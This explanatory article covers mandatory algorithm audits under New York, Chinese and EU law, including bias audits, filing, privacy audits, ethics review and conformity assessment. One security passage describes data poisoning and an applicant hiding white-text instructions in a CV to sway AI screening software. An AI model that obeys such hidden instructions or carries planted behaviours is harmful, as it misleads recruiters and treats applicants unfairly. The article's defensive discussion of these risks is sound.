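# Mandatory algorithm audits: what the law requires and whether an audit can verify fairness, data quality and security

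## What is an algorithm audit, and what does it mean to require one?

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of an algorithmic system against stated criteria, ending in a report. The system may be a program that scores loan applicants, a tool that sorts CVs or a chatbot. The criteria may concern discrimination, data quality or security against attack. For years, most audits were either voluntary or carried out by uninvited outsiders. Laws in China, the European Union and parts of the United States now make some audits compulsory.

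Algorithm audits use a method that predates the laws requiring them. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), University of Pennsylvania computer scientist Danaé Metaxa traces the method to the 1960s, when social scientists began testing whether employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. An early audit of software concerned SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were often missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it termed "display bias". The rivals had only the search results to work from. Under a legal mandate, the company must arrange a check, or submit to one, as a condition of using or selling its system.

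In New York City, for example, an employer may not use a CV-screening tool on applicants unless an independent auditor has completed a "bias audit" of it within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employer must also publish a summary showing the number of applicants in each sex and race category, the rate at which the tool selected them or gave them high scores, and a ratio comparing the groups. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for meeting these requirements. An employer using the tool for the first time may rely on an audit of other employers' data, even if those employers were filling different kinds of jobs, so an accountancy firm's first report could describe how the tool treated applicants for warehouse work. The law does not require the employer to act on a bad result, although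 ordinary discrimination law still applies.

### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards organisation ISO, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far set criteria are met. This definition covers most of what an algorithm audit needs: a system to examine, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. If an audit is meant to inform the public, its conclusion must also be published.

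Defining the system to be audited is difficult. An auditor of the CV tool could examine the model alone, or the model together with the employer's cut-off score and the recruiter who reads the shortlist. Software also changes, so *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the US advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends that auditors disclose which version they examined.

The criteria can come from a statute, an industry standard or the company's own policy. They have to be concrete enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets them (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*). For example, "the tool is fair" is too vague, but an auditor can check whether the tool selects men and women at rates no more than five percentage points apart, even if five points is the wrong standard.

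Evidence includes records, measurements and test results. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes a test, which supplies evidence about a system's behaviour, from an audit, which judges whether that evidence supports a defined claim within a stated scope and under stated assumptions. People often mistake a test for the whole audit, but a system can pass a test that has little bearing on the claim its maker wants to support.

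Lam and colleagues argue that an audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. A risk or impact assessment, by contrast, typically ends in an open list of concerns. Canada's federal institutions, for example, complete an impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system; in 2024 it was a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. Lam and colleagues also want auditors to disclose at least part of their results, and observe that most algorithm audits do not, often because the client has insisted on confidentiality.

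In practice, people use the term much more loosely. Bogen found people using "audit", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. Even one of these terms can cover different activities. Red-teaming, for example, means attacking a system on purpose to draw out bad behaviour, but discovering unforeseen harms requires a broad mix of testers who are free to try what they like, while checking one particular safeguard requires specialists and a fixed protocol. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities, and about two-thirds of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals.

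### First, second and third parties

Auditors have long classified audits by who conducts them. In ISO's scheme, an organisation conducts a first-party audit of itself, a customer or other interested party conducts a second-party audit, and an independent body, such as a certification firm or a regulator, conducts a third-party audit. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) give AI examples in *Outsider Oversight*. A company's ethics team reviewing the company's products is a first party. A public agency that checks facial recognition software for bias when buying it is a second party. The US Food and Drug Administration, examining a medical AI tool before it reaches the market, is a third party. When the developer or user of a system checks it without outsiders, that is a self-assessment, even if the statute calls it something else.

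Sources use different labels for a consultant whom the company pays. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts hired firms as second parties and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the hired firm an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for those the company did not hire, including journalists and non-profits. Sources also disagree about whether uninvited outside work is auditing. Raji and colleagues credit journalists and academics with exposing serious failures but note that such work does not conventionally count as auditing, whereas Metaxa says an AI audit is typically done from outside without the company's consent.

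The simplest definition of a third-party audit is an audit by a body that neither built nor uses the system. Who pays the auditor is a separate fact that readers of the report ought to know. By this definition, New York's bias audits are third-party audits even when the vendor hires the auditor. The distinction matters because outside auditors are easier to believe but may see far less than a company's own staff, who can see the code, the data and the failed experiments. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that the public seldom sees what internal audits find and has little reason to trust them.

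### How a model learns to decide, and what can go wrong

A decision model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past examples. Suppose the vendor of the CV tool holds 50,000 old applications, each with a note of whether the employer hired the person. Software turns every CV into numbers, such as years of experience or how often a given word appears. In the simplest kind of model the score is a weighted sum of those numbers:

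score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's come from the CV and the w's are weights. Training adjusts the weights so that, as far as possible, the people employers hired get high scores and the people they rejected get low ones. Modern models have far more complicated formulas, sometimes with billions of weights, but developers still fit them to examples. The language model behind a chatbot learns to predict the next piece of a text. An employer can instruct such a model to rank CVs even if no one has trained it on hiring records.

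The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of the official text of the EU's AI Act, defines the data used at each stage. Training data are used to fit the system's weights, validation data to tune the learning process, and testing data to evaluate the system independently before sale. Input data are what the system receives in use, here the new applicants' CVs. The article also distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The vendor of the CV tool is a provider, and the employer is a deployer. The employer decides, for example, where to set the cut-off score and whether anyone looks at the CVs below it.

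Bias can enter before any computation starts. If the managers who made those 50,000 decisions favoured men, a model that predicts their decisions accurately will favour men too. Deleting the applicant's sex from the file may not help, because a career break or the name of a women's college partly reveals it. Women are a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. The European Commission's *Employment* page warns that AI "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination" and gives this as a reason why recruitment tools may count as high-risk. High-risk is the Act's term for systems that carry stricter duties because of what people use them for. Bias can also arise later, when someone chooses the cut-off score. A small difference in average scores between groups may do little harm if the cut-off is lenient, but can shut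 out most of a group if it is severe.

Poor data cause a different problem. Records may be out of date or wrongly labelled, or may include so few people from some group that the model learns almost nothing reliable about them. Testing does not always reveal this. If the developer takes the test data from the same files as the training data, both contain the same errors, and the model scores well by reproducing them. Verma and colleagues report that developers often treat documenting their data as slow and optional, which leaves an auditor unable to tell where the records came from or what was done to them.

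Security can also fail at every stage. Someone able to alter the training records can plant a behaviour in the model. Once the tool is in use, an applicant can hide instructions to the software from the recruiter by putting them in a CV as white text on a white page. An intruder may steal the model or the applicants' personal details. Comparing selection rates would not detect any of these problems, so a bias audit cannot replace a security audit.

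### Four kinds of requirement

Legislators have attached the words "audit", "assessment" and "testing" to at least four different duties, and some statutes combine them.

New York's bias audit is a statistical test of outcomes. If the auditor has enough records of real use, the test can show that a tool selected, say, 30% of the men who applied and 20% of the women, and anyone with the same records can repeat the calculation. The test does not show why the rates differ. The women may have had less relevant experience, or the model may have scored them lower for career breaks. Nor does it measure whether the tool picks good employees. Bogen arranges inquiries on a scale from exploratory to specific, and this test is at the specific end. A defined measure is good at prompting action, but a broader inquiry is more likely to find harms that nobody had thought to measure.

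A review of documents and procedures examines how a company built, tested and supervises its system. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms' compliance with their obligations, and much of that work consists of checking what the platform has done and recorded. Lam and colleagues call this approach indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor judges their quality. They use it in their own procedure because, they argue, auditors who run tests themselves lose the distance they need to judge them. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. They work at BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so the cheaper method also suits their business. A thorough review can uncover problems that a table of outcomes doesn't show, such as a developer never testing the tool on older applicants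 or ignoring the result, but it can miss bias in a well-documented model.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The provider must repeat it after a substantial modification. For some systems, the assessment involves a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by an EU state. Verma and colleagues include hiring tools among the systems that notified bodies evaluate. However, the original wording of the European Commission's *Article 43* gives notified bodies a role for some biometric systems and for products under certain older EU laws, while the provider of a hiring tool assesses itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the annex, lists the steps for self-assessment. The provider verifies its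 quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks its design and development process. The EU amended Article 43 in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Act takes full effect only in 2028.

Done well, a conformity assessment examines far more than a bias audit does, and before the product has affected anyone. But it cannot establish how the tool will treat a particular employer's applicants. For the same CV tool, New York requires a narrow check by an outsider, while the EU's original text lets the vendor carry out a broad check itself.

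When testing is done by or for the state, the company doesn't choose the examiner. Verma and colleagues describe how China's 2023 measures on generative AI provide for security assessments and inspections under government authority for services with significant public influence. A state body can demand access that a hired auditor would have to negotiate, and can put competing products through the same test. But it can still miss problems that its test doesn't measure. The US standards institute NIST regularly evaluated facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. As a result, according to Raji and colleagues, it overlooked until 2019 that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

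### What a pass could mean

Under all four duties, a passed audit could show that the system is fair or secure, or only that somebody carried out a prescribed check. Which of these it shows depends partly on whether anyone decided in advance what would count as failure. Bogen urges evaluators to set the threshold of concern before they run a test. New York's law sets no threshold, and the criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for it concern how the company assessed its tool for unequal impact. A tool with a wide gap between groups could presumably meet those criteria if the company had measured the gap properly and disclosed it.

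Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, takes a more modest view of audits, holding that they produce information which regulators, courts or the public must then interpret and use, and that they guarantee nothing by themselves. On this view, a narrow audit is not a failure as long as readers know how narrow it was. But companies have reasons not to draw attention to an audit's limits. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had obtained its photographs of faces, over which it was facing legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union.

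## What audits and reviews does China require?

China's regulators have built up several overlapping duties over the past five years, but the country has no single law on algorithm audits. Companies must file certain algorithms with the internet regulator, audit how they handle personal information, and submit some AI projects to an ethics committee. National standards, which are formally voluntary, add technical detail. One product can fall under all of these. Companies usually do the checks themselves, and the public sees very little of what they find.

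### Filing an algorithm

The filing duty comes from the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), which took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions use "recommendation" in an unusually wide sense that covers personalised feeds, rankings and search filters, but also software that generates content or dispatches work, such as a program that assigns orders to couriers. Every provider of such a service must regularly check its models, data and results. The provisions set no interval or method for this self-assessment and do not require the provider to publish its findings.

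Filing applies to a narrower group of services, those with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The provisions define neither phrase, but roughly, these are services that can spread opinions widely or get people to act together. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to make public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, or one of its provincial offices then has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it grants the filing and issues a number, which the provider must display. Incomplete paperwork is the only ground for refusal in the article on filing, so a filing number shows that a company submitted a self-assessment, but not necessarily that an official agreed with it. A provider that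 files false material can lose its number and be fined.

Providers in this group must also carry out a security assessment under separate state rules. The CAC, the police, and the telecoms and market regulators may also assess an algorithm themselves, set a deadline for fixing problems, and require the provider to supply data and technical help. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential, and the provisions do not require them to publish an assessment.

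Providers of chatbots and other generative services file under the 2023 measures on generative AI. A company that builds a public service on its own model files with the CAC. If its app calls a model that someone else has already filed, the company registers with the local office. Either way, the app must show users the model's name and number. By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 generative services and registered 955 applications, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Eight months earlier the totals were 796 and 481, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The CAC's notice doesn't include the number of refusals, so outsiders can't work out how demanding the process is.

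### Auditing the use of personal information

The compliance audit is a requirement of privacy law, and it covers an algorithm only when the algorithm uses personal data. *China's Personal Information Protection Audit* (Gong, Luo and Wang) traces the duty to two articles of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. The CAC set out the details in Measures that took effect on 1 May 2025. *Administrative Measures for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits* (Hao, 2025) gives an English text of them. A company may use its own staff for the audit or hire a specialised agency.

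How often a company must carry out an audit depends on how many people's data it handles and whether any of them are minors. The Measures set an interval only for the largest companies. For the others, guidelines from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, recommend intervals, according to Gong and colleagues. Companies with data on fewer than 100,000 people come under lighter rules that took effect on 1 September 2026, according to HKU's *China Simplifies Compliance for Small-Scale Personal Information Handlers*. They must carry out an audit at least once every five years, according to the law firm CMS. Companies that handle minors' data must audit that handling every year, and the first report was due by 31 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *China announces audit reporting requirements for minors' data*.

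| People whose data the company handles | Interval between audits |
|---|---|
| More than 10 million | At least every two years |
| 1 million to 10 million | No fixed interval; every three to four years recommended |
| 100,000 to 1 million | No fixed interval; every five years recommended |
| Fewer than 100,000 | At least every five years, using a checklist |
| Minors | Every year, with a report to the local regulator |

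The CAC's 2023 draft was stricter than the final Measures. According to Huld, in *Personal Information Protection Audits in China*, it would have required a yearly audit from any company with data on more than a million people, and one every two years from all others. The final Measures require a company with five million customers to audit itself "regularly", but do not specify how often. They do not apply to state organs or to organisations that the law authorises to manage public affairs, so a government office that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a benefit is exempt from this audit.

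A company must hire an outside auditor only when a regulator orders it to. The regulator may do so when the company's data handling carries serious risks or badly lacks security, when it may infringe the rights of many people, or when a leak or similar incident affects more than a million people (100,000 if the data are sensitive). The company must then hire a specialised agency at its own expense, send the regulator the signed report, correct the problems and report on the corrections within 15 working days of completing them. The same agency may not audit the same company more than three times in a row, and the regulator may not order a second outside audit over the same incident. Gong and colleagues point out that the Measures define neither "serious" nor "many", so a company cannot predict when an order might come.

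The Measures do not require a company to publish the report of an ordinary audit or, outside the special rules for minors, to send it to the regulator. The largest platforms must set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise their audits, but this supervision is not itself a third-party audit.

An annex to the Measures lists what the auditor must examine. For automated decisions, the auditor checks:

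- whether the decisions are transparent and their results "fair and impartial"
- whether the company told people beforehand which data it would use and how the decision might affect them
- whether it assessed the impact on personal information in advance
- whether people can easily refuse a decision that significantly affects them, and get an explanation of it
- whether they can turn off personalised marketing or choose a version that ignores their characteristics
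- whether the company has effective measures against unreasonable differences in prices and other terms.

A final item covers anything else that may affect transparency or fairness. Most of the audit is a review of documents and procedures. For example, an auditor can check whether a company gave notice by reading the notice. But to judge whether results are "fair and impartial", the auditor would have to choose which people to compare, which measure to use, and how large a gap to tolerate, because the annex specifies none of these. Two competent auditors could examine the same system and disagree, so the criterion fails the test that Lam and colleagues set.

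For small companies, the April 2026 draft of the form, Han Kun's *Checklist for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits for Small-Scale Personal Information Processors* (2026), puts all of these points in a single row, which someone at the company marks as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable. This may be reasonable for a shop with a mailing list, but a small company can also run a consequential algorithm, such as one that screens job applicants.

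For security, the annex directs auditors to check encryption, staff permissions, emergency plans and drills. These measures protect the data a company holds but do not specifically address attacks on a model, such as records planted in its training data.

### Ethics review of AI projects

On 3 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures for reviewing the ethics of AI research and development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation. The measures cover projects that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Companies, universities and other institutions that do AI work must set up an ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. If they have no committee, or theirs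 isn't able to do the review, they must entrust it to an outside service centre.

The person in charge of a project submits the plan, the algorithms it will use, the sources of its data, the testing methods and a risk assessment. At least five committee members must attend the meeting. They consider whether the project benefits people, whether the system is controllable, transparent and traceable, and whether it protects privacy. On fairness, they check whether the algorithm's design and the standards for selecting training data are reasonable, and whether the developers have taken steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation". On reliability, they check whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, and whether users can intervene. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it, and can extend this deadline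 in complex cases. It then normally follows up at least every 12 months, and may suspend or end the project.

The main strength of this review is that a committee can object to a lopsided set of training data before anyone has trained a model on it, when the plan is still easy to change. Its main weakness is that it mostly judges intentions. The committee can find that a plan to prevent bias looks sensible, but there may be no results yet to show whether the plan works. The committee also belongs to the institution whose project it is judging, which appoints and funds it but must ensure that it can work independently.

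Three kinds of project need a second opinion from experts convened by a local authority or government department: human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape "social consciousness"; and highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to safety or health. The experts have 30 days to examine whether the committee's opinion complies with the rules and makes sense. The committee then makes the final decision based on their advice. Follow-up on these projects is more frequent, at every six months. A service centre that reviewed a project in the first round may not re-examine it.

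An exemption could remove some of the projects on this list from outside expert review. The expert round may be unnecessary if a project is already subject to filing, registration or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and that process covers ethical compliance. Services that can influence public opinion must file, and Geopolitechs' commentary describes proof of ethics review as part of algorithm filing. If officials apply the exemption on that basis, outside experts will never review many public chatbots, and the only independent check on their ethics will be whatever review the CAC gives the filing.

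The ethics measures contain no fines of their own and refer to existing laws for penalties. Institutions must register their committees and any listed projects on a national platform and report on them to the government every year. The measures do not provide for publishing these reports.

### National standards

Two national standards from 2025 deal directly with algorithms. GB/T 45392-2025 sets security requirements for automated decisions that use personal information, and GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, including how to sample training data and test a model's answers. The "T" means that a standard is recommended, so companies do not have to follow it unless a law, regulation or contract makes it binding. Gong and colleagues say the same of TC260's audit guidelines.

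The difference between voluntary standards and binding rules may be smaller in practice. The binding rules require companies to assess their algorithms but don't explain how, and officials need some standard for judging the results. A company that wants its filing number has good reason to use the standard the state has published. But when a company follows a voluntary standard selectively, outsiders can't easily tell which parts it left out or whether anyone objected.

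### How the duties apply to a delivery platform

Suppose a food delivery platform uses an algorithm to assign orders to riders and set their deadlines. The recommendation provisions cover it because they name dispatching algorithms. The platform must check the algorithm regularly and protect workers' pay and rest. Whether it must file the algorithm is less clear, because assigning orders does not obviously shape public opinion. But in August 2026, Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD Takeaway took part in talks in Beijing that produced a commitment to complete algorithm filing and make it public, according to *外卖平台“破卷向善” 三大平台将在京率先落地“红灯停表”* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻. Filing therefore looks like the expected practice in this industry, whether or not the definition requires it.

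A large platform will have data on more than 10 million customers, so it must audit its use of personal information every two years. The audit covers the dispatch algorithm because it makes decisions using riders' data, including their locations, which the annex treats as sensitive. If the platform develops a new version, the project may need ethics review. It could also count as autonomous decision-making that involves safety risks, because a tight deadline can lead a rider to run a red light. The wording leaves this unclear, and the platform might avoid the expert round anyway if the filing already covers ethics. The standard on automated decisions would apply as a recommendation.

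The platform's own employees could do almost all of this work. The platform would have to use an outsider if a regulator ordered an audit, the project went to expert re-examination, or the platform had no adequate ethics committee. If it added a customer-service chatbot that called another provider's filed model, it would have to register the chatbot locally and display the model's number. The model's builder would have the heavier filing duty.

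These checks may well have missed what riders complained about. Wang Bo, who heads the supervision of online trade at Beijing's market regulator, said riders had told officials that they cared most about how the algorithm calculated delivery times. Some wanted it to stop counting while they waited at red lights. 央视新闻's *从比速度转向比质量 外卖平台如何破解“内卷式”竞争* (2026) reports that the three platforms agreed to try this on some Beijing roads, using live data from the traffic lights. They also agreed to assume that electric bikes average no more than 15 kilometres an hour, and to stop marking riders down when a restaurant is slow. The audit annex doesn't direct auditors to the red-light problem, so an auditor with the platform's records could have found it only by thinking to look for it.

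### What counts as discrimination

New York's bias audit compares outcomes across sex and race. Chinese rules use "discrimination" more broadly and loosely, and the best-known complaint is about prices. In what Chinese speakers call "big-data killing of regulars", a shop or travel site works out that a loyal customer will pay more and charges them more. The recommendation provisions prohibit unreasonable differences in prices and other terms based on consumers' preferences and habits, and the audit annex repeats the point. The customer need not belong to a protected group, so an auditor could detect this practice by comparing what people with different purchase histories are charged for the same product, without considering their sex or ethnicity.

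The main concern for platform workers is that an algorithm treats all of them badly, by setting impossible deadlines or making pay opaque. This is closer to a labour dispute than to discrimination in the American sense. In October 2026, the labour ministry published a 54-article draft that would go further. It would prohibit algorithmic discrimination, require platforms to explain their algorithms to workers, and require a human to review any decision to suspend an account, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*.

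Regulators have been least consistent about content. An early draft of the recommendation provisions prohibited "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels a platform attaches to people to decide what to show them. Toner and colleagues note that the final text dropped this prohibition and kept only a ban on tags built from unlawful or harmful keywords. The 2023 measures on generative AI come closer to the American idea by requiring providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other traits when they choose training data and design models.

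The recommendation provisions, the audit annex and the ethics measures do not require anyone to calculate selection rates for different groups, so an employer in China could put a hiring tool through a full personal information audit without finding out what share of women it rejected.

### Enforcement

The most visible enforcement has come through campaigns. In November 2024 the CAC and three other agencies began a three-month campaign against five problems. 蔡's *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* lists them for companies: feeds that trap users in an "information cocoon", manipulated rankings, harm to platform workers, price discrimination against regular customers, and a lack of services that protect users such as the elderly. The agencies gave companies a checklist and told them to inspect and correct themselves. The CAC announced findings and measures on 22 May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's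 *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action*. Three months later, the Beijing regulator ordered major platforms to publish the basic logic, aims and workings of their recommendation algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025).

The Communist Party's social work department reported that it and other authorities had extended their drive on behalf of platform workers from eight major platforms in 2025 to 25, plus local ones, in 2026 (沈, 2026, *中央社会工作部：开展平台算法综合治理，维护新就业群体合法权益*). In Shanghai, officials are applying a CAC-led "negative list" of practices that consumer-service platforms must avoid, alongside the city's own compliance guidance, according to a reply from the city's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局, 2026, *对市政协十四届四次会议第0685号提案的答复*).

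By 10 November 2026, 18 big platforms in delivery, ride-hailing, freight and parcels had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms covering more than 25 million workers. They signed under guidelines that four government departments had issued in March. According to the newspaper commentary *当平台算法学会“商量”，奔跑者才更有尊严* (王, 2026), Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale dropped fines for late deliveries, the freight platform Huolala promised to cut its overall commission to about 9%, and two ride-hailing firms wrote the local hourly minimum wage into their agreements. Riders who are often late can still lose points, and may have to retrain or stop taking orders for a time. *创新谈丨让外卖员们不再为算法所困* (孙, 2026) adds that platforms disclosed rules on dispatch, pay and worker scores, and that the parcel company ZTO set up a process to screen out malicious complaints and hear appeals.

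Penalties specifically for biased algorithms are much harder to find. In 2025 the CAC's local branches summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). But those totals combine online content, data security and personal information, so they show little about algorithms. *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (Luo, 2026) lists transfers abroad, data collection by apps and their software components, and security incidents as the three priorities for data enforcement in 2026, and does not include fair automated decisions.

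Under the recommendation provisions, a company that fails to file or check its algorithm faces a fine only if it refuses to correct itself or the case is grave. The fine is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform. The provisions set no fine for price discrimination or mistreatment of workers and leave those to other laws. The privacy law allows much larger fines. For serious violations, the maximum is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, according to Huld.

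### Arguments for and against the system

The best argument for China's approach is that it has changed how some algorithms work. Within months of officials hearing that delivery riders were running red lights, platforms were testing a delivery clock that stops. A bias audit in New York can end with a published table and no change to the tool. Zhang Yi, a professor of government at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the state broadcaster that assessing algorithms and negotiating over them early can expose hidden risks as the software changes. China's formal duties also cover more than a bias audit does, and ethics review can begin before a product exists. Companies do most of the work, so the system can reach thousands of services without a large staff of inspectors.

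But the changes for riders came mainly from political pressure and bargaining, and there is little sign that an audit report prompted them. Copying the auditing rules may therefore not produce the same results elsewhere. Protection also depends on which group has the authorities' attention. The 18 agreements cover 25 million of the more than 84 million people in such work, as 王 points out, and leave out smaller platforms, franchises and subcontractors. Both 王 and 孙 warn that signed terms still need monitoring before workers can rely on them.

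Regulators themselves doubt how much they can verify. Wang Bo named four difficulties in supervising algorithms. Platforms treat the core of an algorithm as a trade secret. The code can run to millions of lines, with many variables. The law often doesn't settle what is wrong, for instance whether a delivery should take 25, 30 or 40 minutes. And officials may hold back the industry if they step in too early, or let harm spread if they wait. Trade secrecy remains an obstacle even though the 2022 provisions already require companies to hand over data and technical help. If a regulator in the capital still struggles to examine algorithms despite that power, a company's own statement that its results are "fair and impartial" deserves a good deal of caution.

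Outsiders can do little to check such statements. Platforms have begun to explain their rules, and Meituan has held 11 rounds of disclosure on how it assigns orders, sets pay and decides rewards and penalties, a researcher at its own institute said in Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). These explanations can help a rider contest a penalty, but they don't show how the algorithm's decisions affect different riders. The self-assessments, audit reports and ethics committees' decisions might show this, but China's rules allow companies and officials to keep them private.

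## What do the European Union and US states require?

The European Union, like China, leaves most of the checking to the company that built the system. Its AI Act is far more specific than China's rules about what the company must check and record, but the rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. US states differ in their approaches. Colorado repealed a law that would have required yearly impact assessments of systems that make important decisions about people. Illinois will require outside audits of the largest AI developers, but it won't require those audits to check for bias.

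### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can become high-risk under the AI Act because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

The product route covers AI in goods that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must need an outside safety assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. Software that merely adds convenience or improves performance counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health or safety.

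Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the justice system. A tool that ranks job applicants falls under employment.

A provider can exempt its listed system from the high-risk rules if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must record its reasons before selling the system, show them to a national authority on request, and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the database entry, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley. Without the entry, outsiders could not easily have found out which providers had exempted themselves. The vendor of a CV-ranking tool can't use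 the exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

### What the provider must document

The Act's requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. The vendor of a CV tool must identify and reduce the risks the tool poses, control the quality of its data, and make sure it keeps logs. The vendor must also write instructions for employers, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate and secure.

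The vendor must then document how it meets these requirements. Its technical documentation describes how the tool works and how the vendor built and tested it, in enough detail for an authority or a notified body to judge whether the tool complies. A separate quality management system sets out the vendor's procedures, from design and testing to reporting serious incidents.

The Act does not set a maximum gap between the rates at which a tool selects men and women. Unless a technical standard sets a limit, the vendor chooses its own measure and limit and must justify both in the documentation. This is more demanding than the single line on fairness in China's audit annex, because the vendor has to explain its reasoning. But two vendors whose tools have the same gap could reach opposite conclusions about whether those tools are biased.

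Small companies may use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees that also meet certain financial limits, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This will save them work, but a company's size is a poor guide to how many people its software affects, since a firm with 100 employees could sell a hiring tool to thousands of employers.

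The provider's duties continue after the sale, and it must have a plan for collecting data on how the system performs in use. The Omnibus dropped the idea of a compulsory template for this plan, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026), a study of software that values homes for property tax, points out that the Act does not specify which findings should trigger a review.

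An AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial modifications. A vendor that retrains its CV tool every month in the way it described may therefore never have to repeat the assessment, even if the applicants change a great deal.

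The Act does not require providers to publish their technical documentation, so the public will not see most of this paperwork. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that enforce equality law can ask the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, for any documents they need, and that authority must obtain them from the provider if necessary. A rejected applicant who suspects bias cannot request documents this way but could complain to an equality body.

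### Which uses need an outside assessor

Most of the uses in Annex III do not need an outside assessor.

| System | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice, critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the relevant technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
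| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products under older EU safety laws | Whoever the older law specifies, often a notified body |

The Omnibus confirms the first row. It lists the types of system for which a state can authorise notified bodies, and the only Annex III entries are three kinds of biometric system: those that identify people at a distance, those that sort them into categories, and those that infer their emotions.

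The assessment route for biometric systems depends on harmonised standards, which are detailed specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Commission's text of Article 43, the provider of a biometric system must use a notified body if no standard exists or if it has applied only part of one. Providers can normally choose their own notified body, but the market surveillance authority takes on the role for systems meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities. The vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own system whether or not standards exist, so if there are none, it could also have to work out the criteria itself.

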